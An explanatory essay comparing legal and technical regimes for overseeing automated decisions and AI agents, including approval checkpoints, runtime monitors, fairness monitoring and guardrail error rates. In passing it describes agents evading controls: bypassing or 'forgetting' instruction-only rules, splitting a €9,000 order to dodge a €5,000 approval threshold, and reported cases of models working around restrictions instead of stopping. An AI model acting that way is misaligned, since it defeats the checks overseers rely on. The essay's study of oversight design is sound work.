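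The test depends largely on the word "meaningful", which the Act doesn't define any further. The ICO's earlier guidance on AI describes the reviewer's task more fully. Reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. Their involvement must be active rather than token. Ministers can also make regulations specifying that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful. This power is unusual because a minister could in principle settle by regulation a question that other regimes leave to evidence about what the reviewer did.

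The ICO (2026) published its new guidance as a draft on 31 March, took comments until 29 May, and still presented it as a draft in June. The ICO intends to keep the previous version available until it finishes the update, and to use the new guidance as a basis for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

Organisations seem to find the test hard to apply. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) cites evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO also spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers and Partners, its main finding was that many employers who use such tools are probably making solely automated decisions, often without realising it. Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common this is across the economy. But an employer who wrongly believes that a recruiter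 is making the decisions will not offer rejected candidates any of the four safeguards, so those candidates also lose the chance of a review.

### Singapore's four dimensions

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance written specifically for AI agents by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. Version 1.5, dated 20 May 2026 and updated on 5 June, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary and addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

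Under the framework's four dimensions, an organisation should assess and bound the risks upfront, make humans meaningfully accountable, implement technical controls and processes, and enable end-user responsibility.

To bound the risks, an organisation first decides whether a task suits an agent. IMDA suggests considering how much harm a mistake would do, whether the organisation could reverse it, what data and outside systems the agent can reach, and how freely it can choose its own steps. The organisation then limits the agent to the tools and permissions it needs and gives it its own identity, so that someone can trace its actions to a responsible person or department. Finally, the organisation has to decide whether it can accept the remaining risk.

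Dayos, a company that automates office software, gives IMDA an example from its own IT support. It scored each type of request by how severe a mistake could be, whether it could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now resolves password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample in biweekly audits. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos thus considers whether oversight is practical before it decides what the agent may do.

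Under human accountability, the second dimension, IMDA goes beyond approvals and divides responsibilities among senior leaders, who decide what agents are for and set limits on their use; product teams, who build and test them; cybersecurity teams; and the employees who use them. Contracts should also make clear what outside suppliers are responsible for. This is meant to ensure that when several companies and departments contribute to an agent, at least one of them answers for what it does.

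The technical controls IMDA recommends include safeguards during development, tests before release, a gradual roll-out and continuous monitoring. IMDA prefers fixed rules that the system enforces over written instructions to the agent, especially for risky actions. For instance, if an agent should not use a payment tool, the organisation should block its access instead of telling it not to pay anyone. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to express as fixed rules, such as harmful content, where a second AI model may detect more than fixed rules would.

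The fourth dimension covers people who use agents in their daily work, who need to know what an agent can do, which data it can see and what they remain responsible for. IMDA also recommends training to preserve employees' basic professional skills, since people who no longer know how to do a task will struggle to judge whether an agent has done it properly.

#### Approval checkpoints

IMDA does not expect people to approve everything, and accepts that continuous oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. It advises organisations to define checkpoints for four kinds of action:

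- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending a message or making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions for which the user has asked to be consulted, such as purchases above a certain amount

The request should also be short and clear about the risk, because few people can make sense of pages of raw logs. A yes or no may be enough for access to a database, but for a complex plan it may be better to let the person edit the plan before the agent starts. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require the person to justify either approval or rejection in writing.

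Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, follows a similar pattern. It can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, and this approval lasts only for the session. When it proposes a complicated command, it includes an explanation in plain language. It can request approval again if a command looks suspicious, even if the developer has already allowed a similar one.

#### Auditing the overseers

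IMDA asks organisations to audit the oversight itself, which none of the data protection laws above expressly requires. It suggests tracking how often people reject or change what an agent proposes, and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and very fast responses may indicate automation bias or fatigue. An organisation can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

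These figures are reasons to investigate, but they are weak evidence on their own. An agent that makes few mistakes will also have a low override rate, and a reviewer whose decisions differ from everyone else's may be the only one reading the requests. IMDA is suitably cautious in presenting the figures as possible signals.

How to interpret the numbers also depends on what the reviewers know. IMDA recommends training people to recognise common failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy, and choosing reviewers who know the subject well. Someone without a software background may be unable to judge code that an agent wrote for them, however long they look at it. IMDA also warns reviewers not to rely too heavily on an agent's written reasoning, because it may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

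#### Where the dimensions overlap

Singapore's framework separates human oversight from technical constraints clearly in its headings but less clearly in the detail. IMDA's description of an agent's components lists human approvals as a type of control, alongside access controls and guardrails. Its section on human oversight recommends automated monitoring and advises that systems should refuse an action by default if no human approver can be reached. IMDA also wants organisations to enforce approval requirements through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a requirement that exists only in its instructions.

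This fits the idea of an approval gate, but one of IMDA's cases is harder to classify. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets out which employee records the agent can use, which expenses it can accept and the most it can transfer. IMDA presents this under technical controls. But a director who resets those limits every month, knowing how the last run went, is also exercising anticipatory oversight in Baum and Laux's sense.

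### NIST, ISO and South Korea

The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is another voluntary document. Version 1.0, from January 2023, organises the work into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, each with numbered subcategories. Human oversight has no function of its own, but several subcategories deal with it:

- **GOVERN 3.2** asks for policies that define and differentiate people's roles and responsibilities in working with AI systems and overseeing them.
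- **MAP 3.4** covers the proficiency of operators and practitioners.
- **MAP 3.5** asks organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight.
- **MANAGE 2.4** asks for mechanisms, and assigned responsibilities, for overriding or switching off a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use.

The technical counterparts are mostly under Measure. MEASURE 2.6 covers safety, including whether a system can fail safely and whether its residual risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and MEASURE 2.7 covers security and resilience. NIST therefore separates human oversight from technical constraints at the level of individual tasks, although MANAGE 2.4 combines them.

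In MAP 3.5, NIST asks for oversight in line with the organisation's own policies, but leaves the organisation to decide when a person must review a decision and what that person must be able to do. A bank with a weak policy could document it thoroughly and still have weak oversight.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, specifies a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. Adoption is voluntary, but an outside auditor can certify that an organisation conforms. Annex A lists reference controls covering matters such as roles and responsibilities, staff competence, testing, monitoring and event logs. None is titled "human oversight", which appears mainly in the accompanying guidance in Annex B. That guidance suggests, for example, that human reviewers check outputs and have the authority to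 override them.

An organisation seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification must justify leaving out any Annex A control, but it need not follow the guidance in Annex B. A certificate therefore shows that the organisation manages its AI systematically and has assigned roles, but it is weaker evidence that a particular loan officer can reverse a refusal. The standard distinguishes human resources from technical ones, but it treats oversight as one way of using AI responsibly, not as a requirement with its own content.

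South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is much closer to the EU approach. It applies special duties to "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used to screen loan applications. Under Article 34, businesses that offer such AI, or products and services based on it, must have plans for managing risk, explaining results as far as technically feasible, and protecting users. They must also provide for human management and supervision of the system, and keep records of their safety and reliability measures.

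Human supervision is a separate item in that list, so a good risk management plan does not replace it. Article 34 has no equivalent of the five abilities that the EU's AI Act requires supervisors to have, or of its conditions for the people who oversee. Korean businesses have to look to subordinate rules and government guidelines for the detail. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, so there has been little enforcement to show what counts as adequate supervision.

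### Human judgement over the use of force

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapon systems. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires that the design of such weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban them.

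The technical duties are separate. Developers must verify and validate the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against adversaries who try to interfere with it. The weapon must keep its engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

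The human duties start with the interface. Trained operators must be able to understand it readily, and it must give them clear procedures for turning the weapon's functions on and off. Operators and commanders need training in what the weapon can and can't do. Those who authorise or use it must take appropriate care and comply with the law of war. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them.

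The word "appropriate" is broad. The directive does not require a human in the loop to approve each target, so a commander might exercise the required judgement earlier, by deciding where to deploy a defensive weapon, for how long and against which kinds of target. Defenders of this flexibility can point out that some weapons intercept incoming missiles too quickly for anyone to approve each shot. But the longer a weapon operates and the more the situation changes, the less the commander's original judgement applies to the person or object it eventually hits. The directive's limits on time and area address this problem by using a technical constraint to keep the human decision from becoming out of date.

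### Where the regimes disagree

| Instrument | Status | Technical duty | Human duty | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | None in the article; security and data protection by design elsewhere | Intervene on request where the decision rests on contract or consent | The organisation taking the decision, which may be a scoring agency |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Binding | None in these articles; similar duties elsewhere | Intervene on request in any significant, solely automated decision | The organisation taking the decision |
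| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Voluntary | Limit access, test, roll out gradually, monitor | Approve actions at checkpoints; audit the approvals | Organisations deploying agents, with some duties for users |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Evaluate safety, security and resilience | Define and document oversight; assign responsibility for shutdown | Any organisation that adopts it |
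| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Test, monitor and log, where applicable | Assign roles; oversight mainly in guidance | The organisation running the management system |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 34 | Binding | Plan and carry out risk management | Manage and supervise high-impact AI | Businesses offering the AI or services based on it |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Department of Defense | Verify, validate and test realistically | Exercise appropriate judgement over force | Commanders, operators and reviewing officials |

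The regimes differ most in what happens when an organisation adds a person to the process. Under the GDPR and its UK counterpart, a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the rules on automated decisions, and the applicant loses the rights that go with them. This gives a bank a reason to overstate its officers' involvement, which is why courts and regulators look so closely at what the officers do. The AI Act doesn't create this incentive, because its duty of oversight still applies when a person makes the decision.

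They also bring the person in at different times. Singapore calls for human approval before an agent does something irreversible. UK law allows a bank to refuse a loan automatically and have an officer review the decision if the applicant complains. This suits loans better than missile strikes or database deletions because a loan refusal can be reversed, but applicants who don't complain, including those who don't know they can, get no human review. The US directive allows people to exercise the relevant judgement well before a weapon is used.

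A multinational bank can't satisfy all of these regimes with a single reviewer at one point in the process. An officer who hears appeals meets the UK safeguard, but can't stop an AI agent from sending 10,000 mistaken refusals overnight. An engineer who approves changes to the agent's permissions might prevent them, but has no authority to grant an applicant a loan.

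## Why can rules built into software not do the whole job?

Technical constraints have advantages over human reviewers. They can stop an action before it does harm, whereas a person who reads the logs the next morning can't recall a payment that has already gone out. They also run on every case, and fatigue doesn't affect them.

How much an organisation can rely on a constraint depends on where engineers put it. Besanson (2026) ranks four places in *SARC*, a proposed architecture for controlling AI agents. An instruction in the agent's prompt is the weakest, because the agent can ignore it. Code that checks the agent's actions before passing them on is stronger, but the agent may find a route that avoids the check. A tool that itself refuses the action is stronger again, because the agent can't get round it. Controls outside the agent's process, such as network permissions, are the strongest.

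A hard limit can also rule out an action completely, which a finite penalty during training can't do. Suppose an agent can either do nothing and earn zero, or take an action that has probability ε of breaking a rule and incurring a penalty M, and otherwise earns a reward G. The action's expected value is (1 − ε)G − εM, which is above zero whenever ε is smaller than G/(G + M). With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 999, an agent that maximises its expected reward will take the risk whenever the chance of a violation is below one in a thousand. As Besanson points out, a larger finite penalty lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero.

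### What a monitor can enforce

There is a mathematical limit on the policies that such constraints can enforce. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps as it runs and halt it when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls work this way, as do most access controls in operating systems. The monitor knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do later or what it would have done with different inputs. Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

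- One can judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a policy that meets these conditions a safety property. The term means only that some specified bad thing never happens, whether or not that thing is dangerous.

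Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" the first time the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts it. The bank's €50,000 cap is even simpler to enforce, because the monitor needs no memory of earlier steps.

A rule that nobody may be denied a service forever is not a safety property, because a monitor can never detect that it has been broken. However long a customer has waited, the program might still serve them at the next step. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property. A bank could monitor a promise to answer every applicant within 30 days, but not a promise to answer them eventually.

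Even then, halting the program on day 30 would not produce an answer. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin and colleagues (2012) refine Schneider's account by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and no monitor can prevent time from passing. A more powerful monitor that can insert its own actions could send an automatic refusal on the last day. The bank would then meet its deadline, but the applicant might reasonably feel that nobody had considered the application.

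If a bank runs several Schneider-style monitors side by side, it enforces all their rules together, and adding a new rule never breaks an old one. But this is partly because a program that does nothing can't violate a safety property. For example, loan software that refused everyone would never exceed its cap.

Schneider's result does not cover every use of software. Compilers and theorem provers can analyse all of a program's possible runs from its code, and Schneider left open how much more they could enforce. Engineers can also replace a policy they can't enforce with a stricter one they can. For example, whether a program leaks a secret depends on how its output would have changed if the secret had been different, so engineers can't detect a leak by watching a single run. A ban on sending messages after reading a file prevents such leaks, but it also blocks harmless messages.

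### Equal treatment across many decisions

Some policies apply to a whole set of runs, and *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls these policies hyperproperties. Response time is one of the paper's examples. A monitor can check whether the average response time within one run stays below a second. But if the policy is that the average over all runs must stay below a second, a slow run may be acceptable because the others are fast.

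If each loan application counts as one run, equal treatment is a policy of this kind, because nobody can tell from one refused application whether the bank refuses women more often than men. A common measure of equal treatment is demographic parity, which requires that two groups' probabilities of approval differ by no more than a chosen margin.

The same is true of fairness between individuals. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, treat the requirement that similar people get the same result as a hyperproperty, because a violation always involves a pair of people. Their method joins two copies of a neural network and searches for any pair of similar applicants who get different results. This can prove that a network is fair before anyone uses it, but only under the definition of "similar" that its developers chose. The search is also computationally hard in general.

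However, the definition of a run can be chosen. If a bank treats a whole year's lending as a single run, a monitor that remembers past decisions can compare approval rates as it goes. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) does this by splitting one continuous stream of events into many independent trials. A prototype in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) estimates after every decision how fairly a bank is treating applicants from different backgrounds, and its margin of error narrows as decisions accumulate. Schneider's limit is therefore less of an obstacle to monitoring fairness than it first appears.

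A monitor can even enforce a fairness target. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, describe two companies that bid equally for advertising space, so each should get between 40% and 60% of the slots. Suppose company A has had 40 of the first 100 slots. If the next one went to company B, A's share would fall to 40/101, just below the minimum, so a simple controller gives it to A. Cano and colleagues find this too abrupt. Their controller intervenes with a probability that rises as the shares move away from the target.

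Loan decisions can wrong individuals in a way that giving an advertiser one slot later than expected does not. *Fairness Shields* (2024) proposes to guarantee fairness between groups over a fixed period by changing as few decisions as possible. Under such a scheme, whether an applicant gets a loan could depend on how the bank treated earlier applicants. Approval rates would match across groups, but a loan officer would struggle to explain the result in terms of the applicant's own finances.

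Equal approval rates can also hide unequal treatment. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) gives an abstract example that can be applied to lending. Suppose a bank approves only men born on odd dates and women born on even dates. If birth dates split evenly, half of each group gets a loan, and a monitor of approval rates detects no difference. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision if they had belonged to the other group.

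Another measure, equalised odds, compares error rates between groups, so the monitor needs to know which predictions were correct. One test by Baumeister and colleagues used data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend, and the monitor had to allow two years to see whether each person did. A bank, however, never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

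Someone also has to interpret what the monitor finds. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) used their monitoring tool to examine content moderation by the Google Play Store in December 2025. Automated systems made more than 90% of the decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends. The pattern may reflect when German-speaking moderators were at work. The figures don't show whether German users were better off with more human moderation on weekdays, or worse off because their treatment depended on the day.

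Human reviewers who look at one file at a time have the same limitation as a monitor without memory. A loan officer who sees a single refusal cannot detect a difference between groups. To oversee this kind of risk, a person needs figures for many decisions, and software has to collect them.

### Cases the rule's author did not foresee

A rule may be enforceable and still give the wrong result. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but Hart asked whether it also excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Beyond a core of clear cases, the rule's wording doesn't settle what it covers.

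Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied to Hart that even a rule's clear cases are less certain than they look. His example was a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is far from obvious that a rule against vehicles should keep it out. Schauer (2008), in the *New York University Law Review*, explains that Fuller took Hart to believe that the ordinary meaning of a rule's words determines its clear cases, and offered the truck as a counterexample.

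The two philosophers point to different problems for software. In Hart's example, the rule's wording leaves open whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle. A park keeper who meets one can ask a colleague or consider what the rule is for, but an automatic gate has to open or stay shut. Its programmer must therefore settle the question in advance, perhaps by defining a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. That definition makes the gate predictable, but it also shuts out electric wheelchairs.

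Fuller's truck is harder to deal with because the software would not detect anything doubtful about it. The same is true of the loan applicant who missed four payments while in hospital. The applicant certainly missed the payments, and nothing about the application would cause the software to flag it as unusual.

Software can include exceptions to its rules, but these are also rules, with unclear cases of their own. The bank could tell its software to ignore payments missed during a hospital stay, and this would probably help many people. It would still be unclear whether the exception applied to a parent who missed payments while caring for a child in hospital, or to someone who was too ill to work but stayed at home. Banks should improve their rules as they meet such cases, but the applicant whose case reveals the gap still needs someone who can depart from the current rules.

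A language model might handle these cases better than a fixed rule. Given Hart's rule and a description of the wheelchair, it would probably let the wheelchair in. Using a model is a serious option for requirements that nobody can state precisely, but it replaces a predictable rule with a prediction that may be wrong. Besanson advises against using a second language model to check whether an action is acceptable while an agent is running, because the check would be as unpredictable as the behaviour it is meant to limit. Kaptein and colleagues require that the same inputs always produce the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

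### How often guardrails fail

A guardrail that compares a price with a limit will rarely make a mistake. Error rates become important when software has to recognise that an action is harmful. Koch summarises several studies of this problem:

- In *Agent-SafetyBench*, no agent achieved a safety score above 60%.
- In *WebGuard*, leading models without special safeguards predicted the outcomes of web actions with less than 60% accuracy, and recognised fewer than 60% of the high-risk ones.
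- In *ToolSafe*, guardrails that checked each step reduced harmful uses of tools under attack by 65% on average. They also raised the completion of legitimate tasks by about 10%.

Developers have since replaced many of the models in these tests, and current ones may do much better. The *ToolSafe* result also suggests that guardrails need not make an agent less useful. But a 65% reduction still leaves about a third of the harmful actions.

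In the more recent *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated robots and other agents that act in the physical world. They tested a separate layer of software that checks an agent's actions before and during execution. Over 1,000 randomised trials, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions and missed the other 3.8%. Other methods that checked actions in advance intercepted unauthorised actions equally well.

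The results were weaker when conditions changed after an action had begun. The agent carried on unsafely in every such trial without the extra layer, and in 22.2% of them with it. The layer detected 61.3% of violations during execution, while the five comparison methods detected none. An organisation that relied on the layer alone would therefore still miss more than a third of these violations. The trials were simulated, so they don't show how often this would happen with real robots.

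A constraint is only as reliable as the software's ability to recognise when it applies, which helps explain such failures. In Besanson's simulated purchasing task, repeated with 50 different random starting points, the SARC system allowed no violations of its hard rules as long as it could test their conditions exactly. When Besanson introduced errors into the checks, violations appeared roughly in line with the errors.

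A stricter guardrail also blocks more legitimate actions. For hard limits, Besanson accepts this and sends the blocked cases to a person. Less reliable detection therefore creates more work for human reviewers, whose capacity is limited.

An agent may also avoid a guardrail without anyone intending it to. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to write and run code might start new processes or contact outside systems in ways their policy checks can't observe. Their guarantees hold only while the agent stays inside the environment the checks cover. They recommend restricting or isolating code execution in high-risk uses, which adds another technical constraint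 beneath the first.

### Which requirements suit a runtime rule?

Koch offers a method for deciding which requirements to assign to a runtime guardrail. A company identifies an objective in a standard or its own policy, then rewrites it as a record with seven elements: who acts, what they do, what it affects, the condition to test, the resulting decision, the evidence to keep, and the person or team responsible. Koch illustrates the method with the purchasing agent mentioned earlier, which compares quotes and drafts orders for a company. The table applies the method to three of the company's requirements.

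| Element | Order only from approved suppliers | Get human approval above €5,000 | Keep supplier rankings fair and contestable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| Action | Create a purchase order | Create a purchase order | Rank suppliers |
| What it affects | The supplier's account | The company's money | Suppliers' chances of winning business |
| Condition | The supplier is on the approved list | The price is above €5,000 | None that software can test reliably |
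| Decision | Allow or deny | Hold the order and ask a person | Audit periodically; have a person review exceptions |
| Evidence | Signed record of the check and the order | Approval token, requester's identity and time | Audit reports, explanations and a register of exceptions |
| Responsible | The procurement department | Whoever sets the threshold | Whoever answers for the ranking method |

Koch then uses six criteria to assess how well each requirement suits enforcement at runtime. A requirement is a good candidate if the harm must be prevented in advance, the software can observe everything relevant before the action, and the rule is precise. It should also call for little social or ethical judgement, concern mistakes that are hard to undo, and leave clear evidence of what happened.

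The approved-supplier rule does well on nearly all of these. The supplier's identity is in the order, the approved list is in a database, and a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. The €5,000 threshold is just as easy to check. Koch chose the figure for illustration, and neither ISO nor NIST prescribes one. Both rules work better if engineers have already limited the agent to purchasing tools, because this leaves it fewer ways to spend money without triggering either rule.

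The requirement to rank suppliers fairly is poorly suited to a software rule. A cheap supplier with a short record may deserve a chance, or the company may have good reason to prefer one that delivered during a shortage. People can disagree about this even when they have all the facts. Unfairness may also become visible only over many rankings, for instance if the agent consistently places small firms last. A company could easily enforce a rule that at least one small firm must appear in the top three, but that rule would be much narrower than fairness and would not help a supplier contest a ranking. Koch therefore assigns this requirement to the design of the ranking method, later audits and human review of exceptions.

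Koch has not tested the proposed method on working systems, and its six criteria can conflict. For example, an unfair ranking may lead straight to a contract that is expensive to cancel. That is a reason to intervene early, but the software can't judge the ranking. A company could use a runtime rule to delay the contract until someone has looked at the ranking.

### Can software enforce the human part too?

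Koch's threshold is easy to get around, because an agent that needs equipment worth €9,000 could place two orders of €4,500, neither of which would require approval. A defender of technical constraints can fairly reply that the rule is badly written and that a better one would count what the agent has already ordered. More generally, much of what looks like human judgement may require only a good memory and access to the right records.

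Kaptein and colleagues give the most general version of this reply. In their framework, a policy is a function with four inputs: the agent's identity, everything it has done so far in the task, the action it now proposes, and a shared record of relevant activity by the organisation's other agents. The function returns the probability that the proposed action would break the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

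The extra inputs let an organisation catch violations that no single step reveals. An agent may be allowed to read a customer database and send emails, but the policy can stop it from emailing outsiders after it has read confidential records. This applies Schneider's rule about files and messages to AI agents. The shared record extends the rule to several agents. If a bank must keep its advisers' information from its traders, the policy can stop an agent that has seen data on one side from using data on the other, even if the agent's permissions allow both.

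The framework also combines the results of many policies by multiplying the probabilities that the action complies with each one and subtracting the product from one. If ten policies each give a 5% chance of a violation, the combined figure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The organisation might then block an action that is unlikely to violate any single policy. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers currently indicate how serious a concern is, because nobody yet has enough labelled data to turn them into true probabilities.

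Besanson goes further and writes the human oversight requirement itself as a constraint. In the SARC example, a company decides that effective oversight of its purchasing agent under Article 14 means human approval of large orders. When the agent is about to create a purchase order of €50,000 or more, the software suspends the order and sends it to an operator, who has 600 seconds to approve, reject or change it. A changed order has to pass the checks again. If nobody replies in time, the software rejects the order.

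Besanson suggests the same approach for access to essential services, the high-risk category that includes credit scoring, with every denial sent to a person. At the bank, the loan officer, who is now on the loop for most refusals, would then be in the loop for all of them.

This is a strong answer to the claim that human oversight can't be built into software. The agent can't forget to ask for approval or treat silence as consent. An auditor can also check the system's records against its written rules to see whether every large order triggered a request and received the prescribed response. Many organisations that rely on a written procedure could not provide comparable evidence.

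But like any approval gate, the constraint ensures only that the system asks a person and waits for an answer. An operator who approves the order after four seconds satisfies it as fully as one who notices that the supplier's address is also an employee's home address. The approval policy in Kaptein and colleagues' framework likewise checks whether an approval step appears in the agent's history. They warn that sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy "the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose".

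The €50,000 constraint also covers only part of Article 14. It gives the operator a chance to reject the agent's proposal, but it doesn't help them understand the agent's limits, interpret its output or resist automation bias. Besanson says that SARC certifies neither legal compliance nor safety. People have to decide what the law requires and translate it into thresholds and time limits. If they get this wrong, the system will enforce the wrong rule.

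A company could further constrain the operator by disabling the approval button for the first minute or requiring a written reason. This might well encourage more careful work, but an operator can wait out the minute or paste in the same sentence every time. The company could then use a language model to assess the reasons, which might catch the laziest ones. But the model would be another guardrail that can make mistakes, and someone would have to decide what counts as a good reason for approving an order.

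## What is a person supposed to add?

Lawmakers who require a person in an automated decision rarely specify what that person is for. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles that lawmakers might intend. The person may correct the system's outputs, take over when it breaks down, give reasons for its decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, or answer for the result. The person may also slow the process down, help people use the system, preserve a job, or show that somebody has done something about the risk.

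The powers a person needs depend on their role. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains decisions needs to understand how the system reached them but does not need the power to change them.

Better software would weaken some reasons for having a person more than others. If a bank employs a loan officer only because its scoring model makes mistakes, a more accurate model weakens the case for the officer. The improvement matters much less if the officer is there to listen to applicants or to answer for refusals.

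### Catching errors

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. It flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often nobody was checking, and charged the claimants with fraud. If they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. No official took part in any of these steps. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had been involved. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding.

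The reviewers probably helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But 44% is still a very high error rate, and a competently designed system might have had a lower one without any reviewers.

Whether review reduces errors depends on how often the software is wrong (*e*), what share of its errors the reviewer corrects (*c*), and what share of its correct decisions the reviewer spoils (*s*). Review helps only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, so *e* must exceed *s*/(*c* + *s*). Suppose a loan officer corrects half of the software's errors and spoils 2% of its correct decisions. If the software gets 200 of 1,000 applications wrong, the officer corrects 100 and adds 16 new errors, leaving 116. If it gets only 20 wrong, the officer corrects 10 and adds about 20, leaving about 30. This officer adds more errors than they correct once the software's error rate falls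 below about 4%.

Organisations often buy a system because it outperforms people, and then ask people to check it. An overseer can still be useful without being more accurate than the software overall, as long as they are good at choosing when to intervene.

People also bring their own biases and inconsistencies. One study that Crootof and colleagues cite found that juvenile court judges gave longer sentences, on average, in the week after the local university's football team unexpectedly lost. A conventional scoring model would at least give the same loan application the same score every week. Overseers may also be biased in when they follow a system's advice. A loan officer, for example, might make exceptions mainly for applicants who remind them of themselves.

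This makes it less certain that people will correct a system's bias. Facial recognition has been less accurate for Black women than for white men, which may be one reason lawmakers in the EU and Colorado wanted people to verify matches. Verification helps if the reviewers are less biased than the system, but reviewers who share its bias will tend to confirm its mistakes.

### Distrusting the overseer too

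In separate work, Laux argues that institutions should design oversight on the assumption that both overseers and machines may fail. The idea comes from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka observed that democracies earn trust partly by building distrust into their institutions, through elections, limited terms and independent courts. Citizens can rely on officials more safely because the system does not depend on every official being competent and honest.

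Laux identifies two main weaknesses in overseers. They may lack competence, or their incentives may be wrong, as when an auditor wants repeat business from the company it audits. Laux proposes six principles to address these weaknesses:

- **Justification:** organisations explain why their oversight should work, preferably with evidence from tests.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they don't come to depend on one client.
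- **Collective decisions:** groups take some decisions, so that one person's bias or bad motive matters less.
- **Limited powers:** no single oversight body gathers too much authority.
- **Accountability:** people can challenge failed oversight through appeals or the courts.
- **Transparency:** organisations disclose how their oversight works, including any use of AI to assist it.

Some of these principles conflict. Rotating auditors protects their independence but gives them less time to build experience. Groups can cancel out or amplify their members' biases. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match, which Laux considers almost always too few for pooling judgements to improve accuracy. Requiring both to agree should still reduce false matches if they judge independently.

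Laux intends the principles mainly for public bodies, and to improve human control rather than replace it. But an institution that tests its overseers may find that they make its decisions less accurate. If their only purpose was to catch errors, the institution would then have little reason to keep them.

### Handling the unforeseen

Software often relies on assumptions that are usually true, and a person can correct for the cases where they are false. A program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that the surgeon can give a blood transfusion. If the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, a doctor who knows this will adjust the estimate or the treatment. Crootof and colleagues call this situational correction. They also describe a resilience role, in which a person takes over when the system itself fails, as a pilot does when the autopilot has put the plane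 into a dive.

Better software could take over much of this work too. Developers could add a question about transfusions, and AI models now cope with many more unfamiliar situations than they did in 2023. A backup doesn't have to be human either, since an aircraft can carry a second control system built differently from the first. People make useful backups because they tend to fail in different circumstances from software, but this advantage depends on performance and could change.

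The human backup may also become less effective as the software improves. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021. The automatic throttle malfunctioned, but the pilots, used to its reliability, did not check the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they could not recover from the dive.

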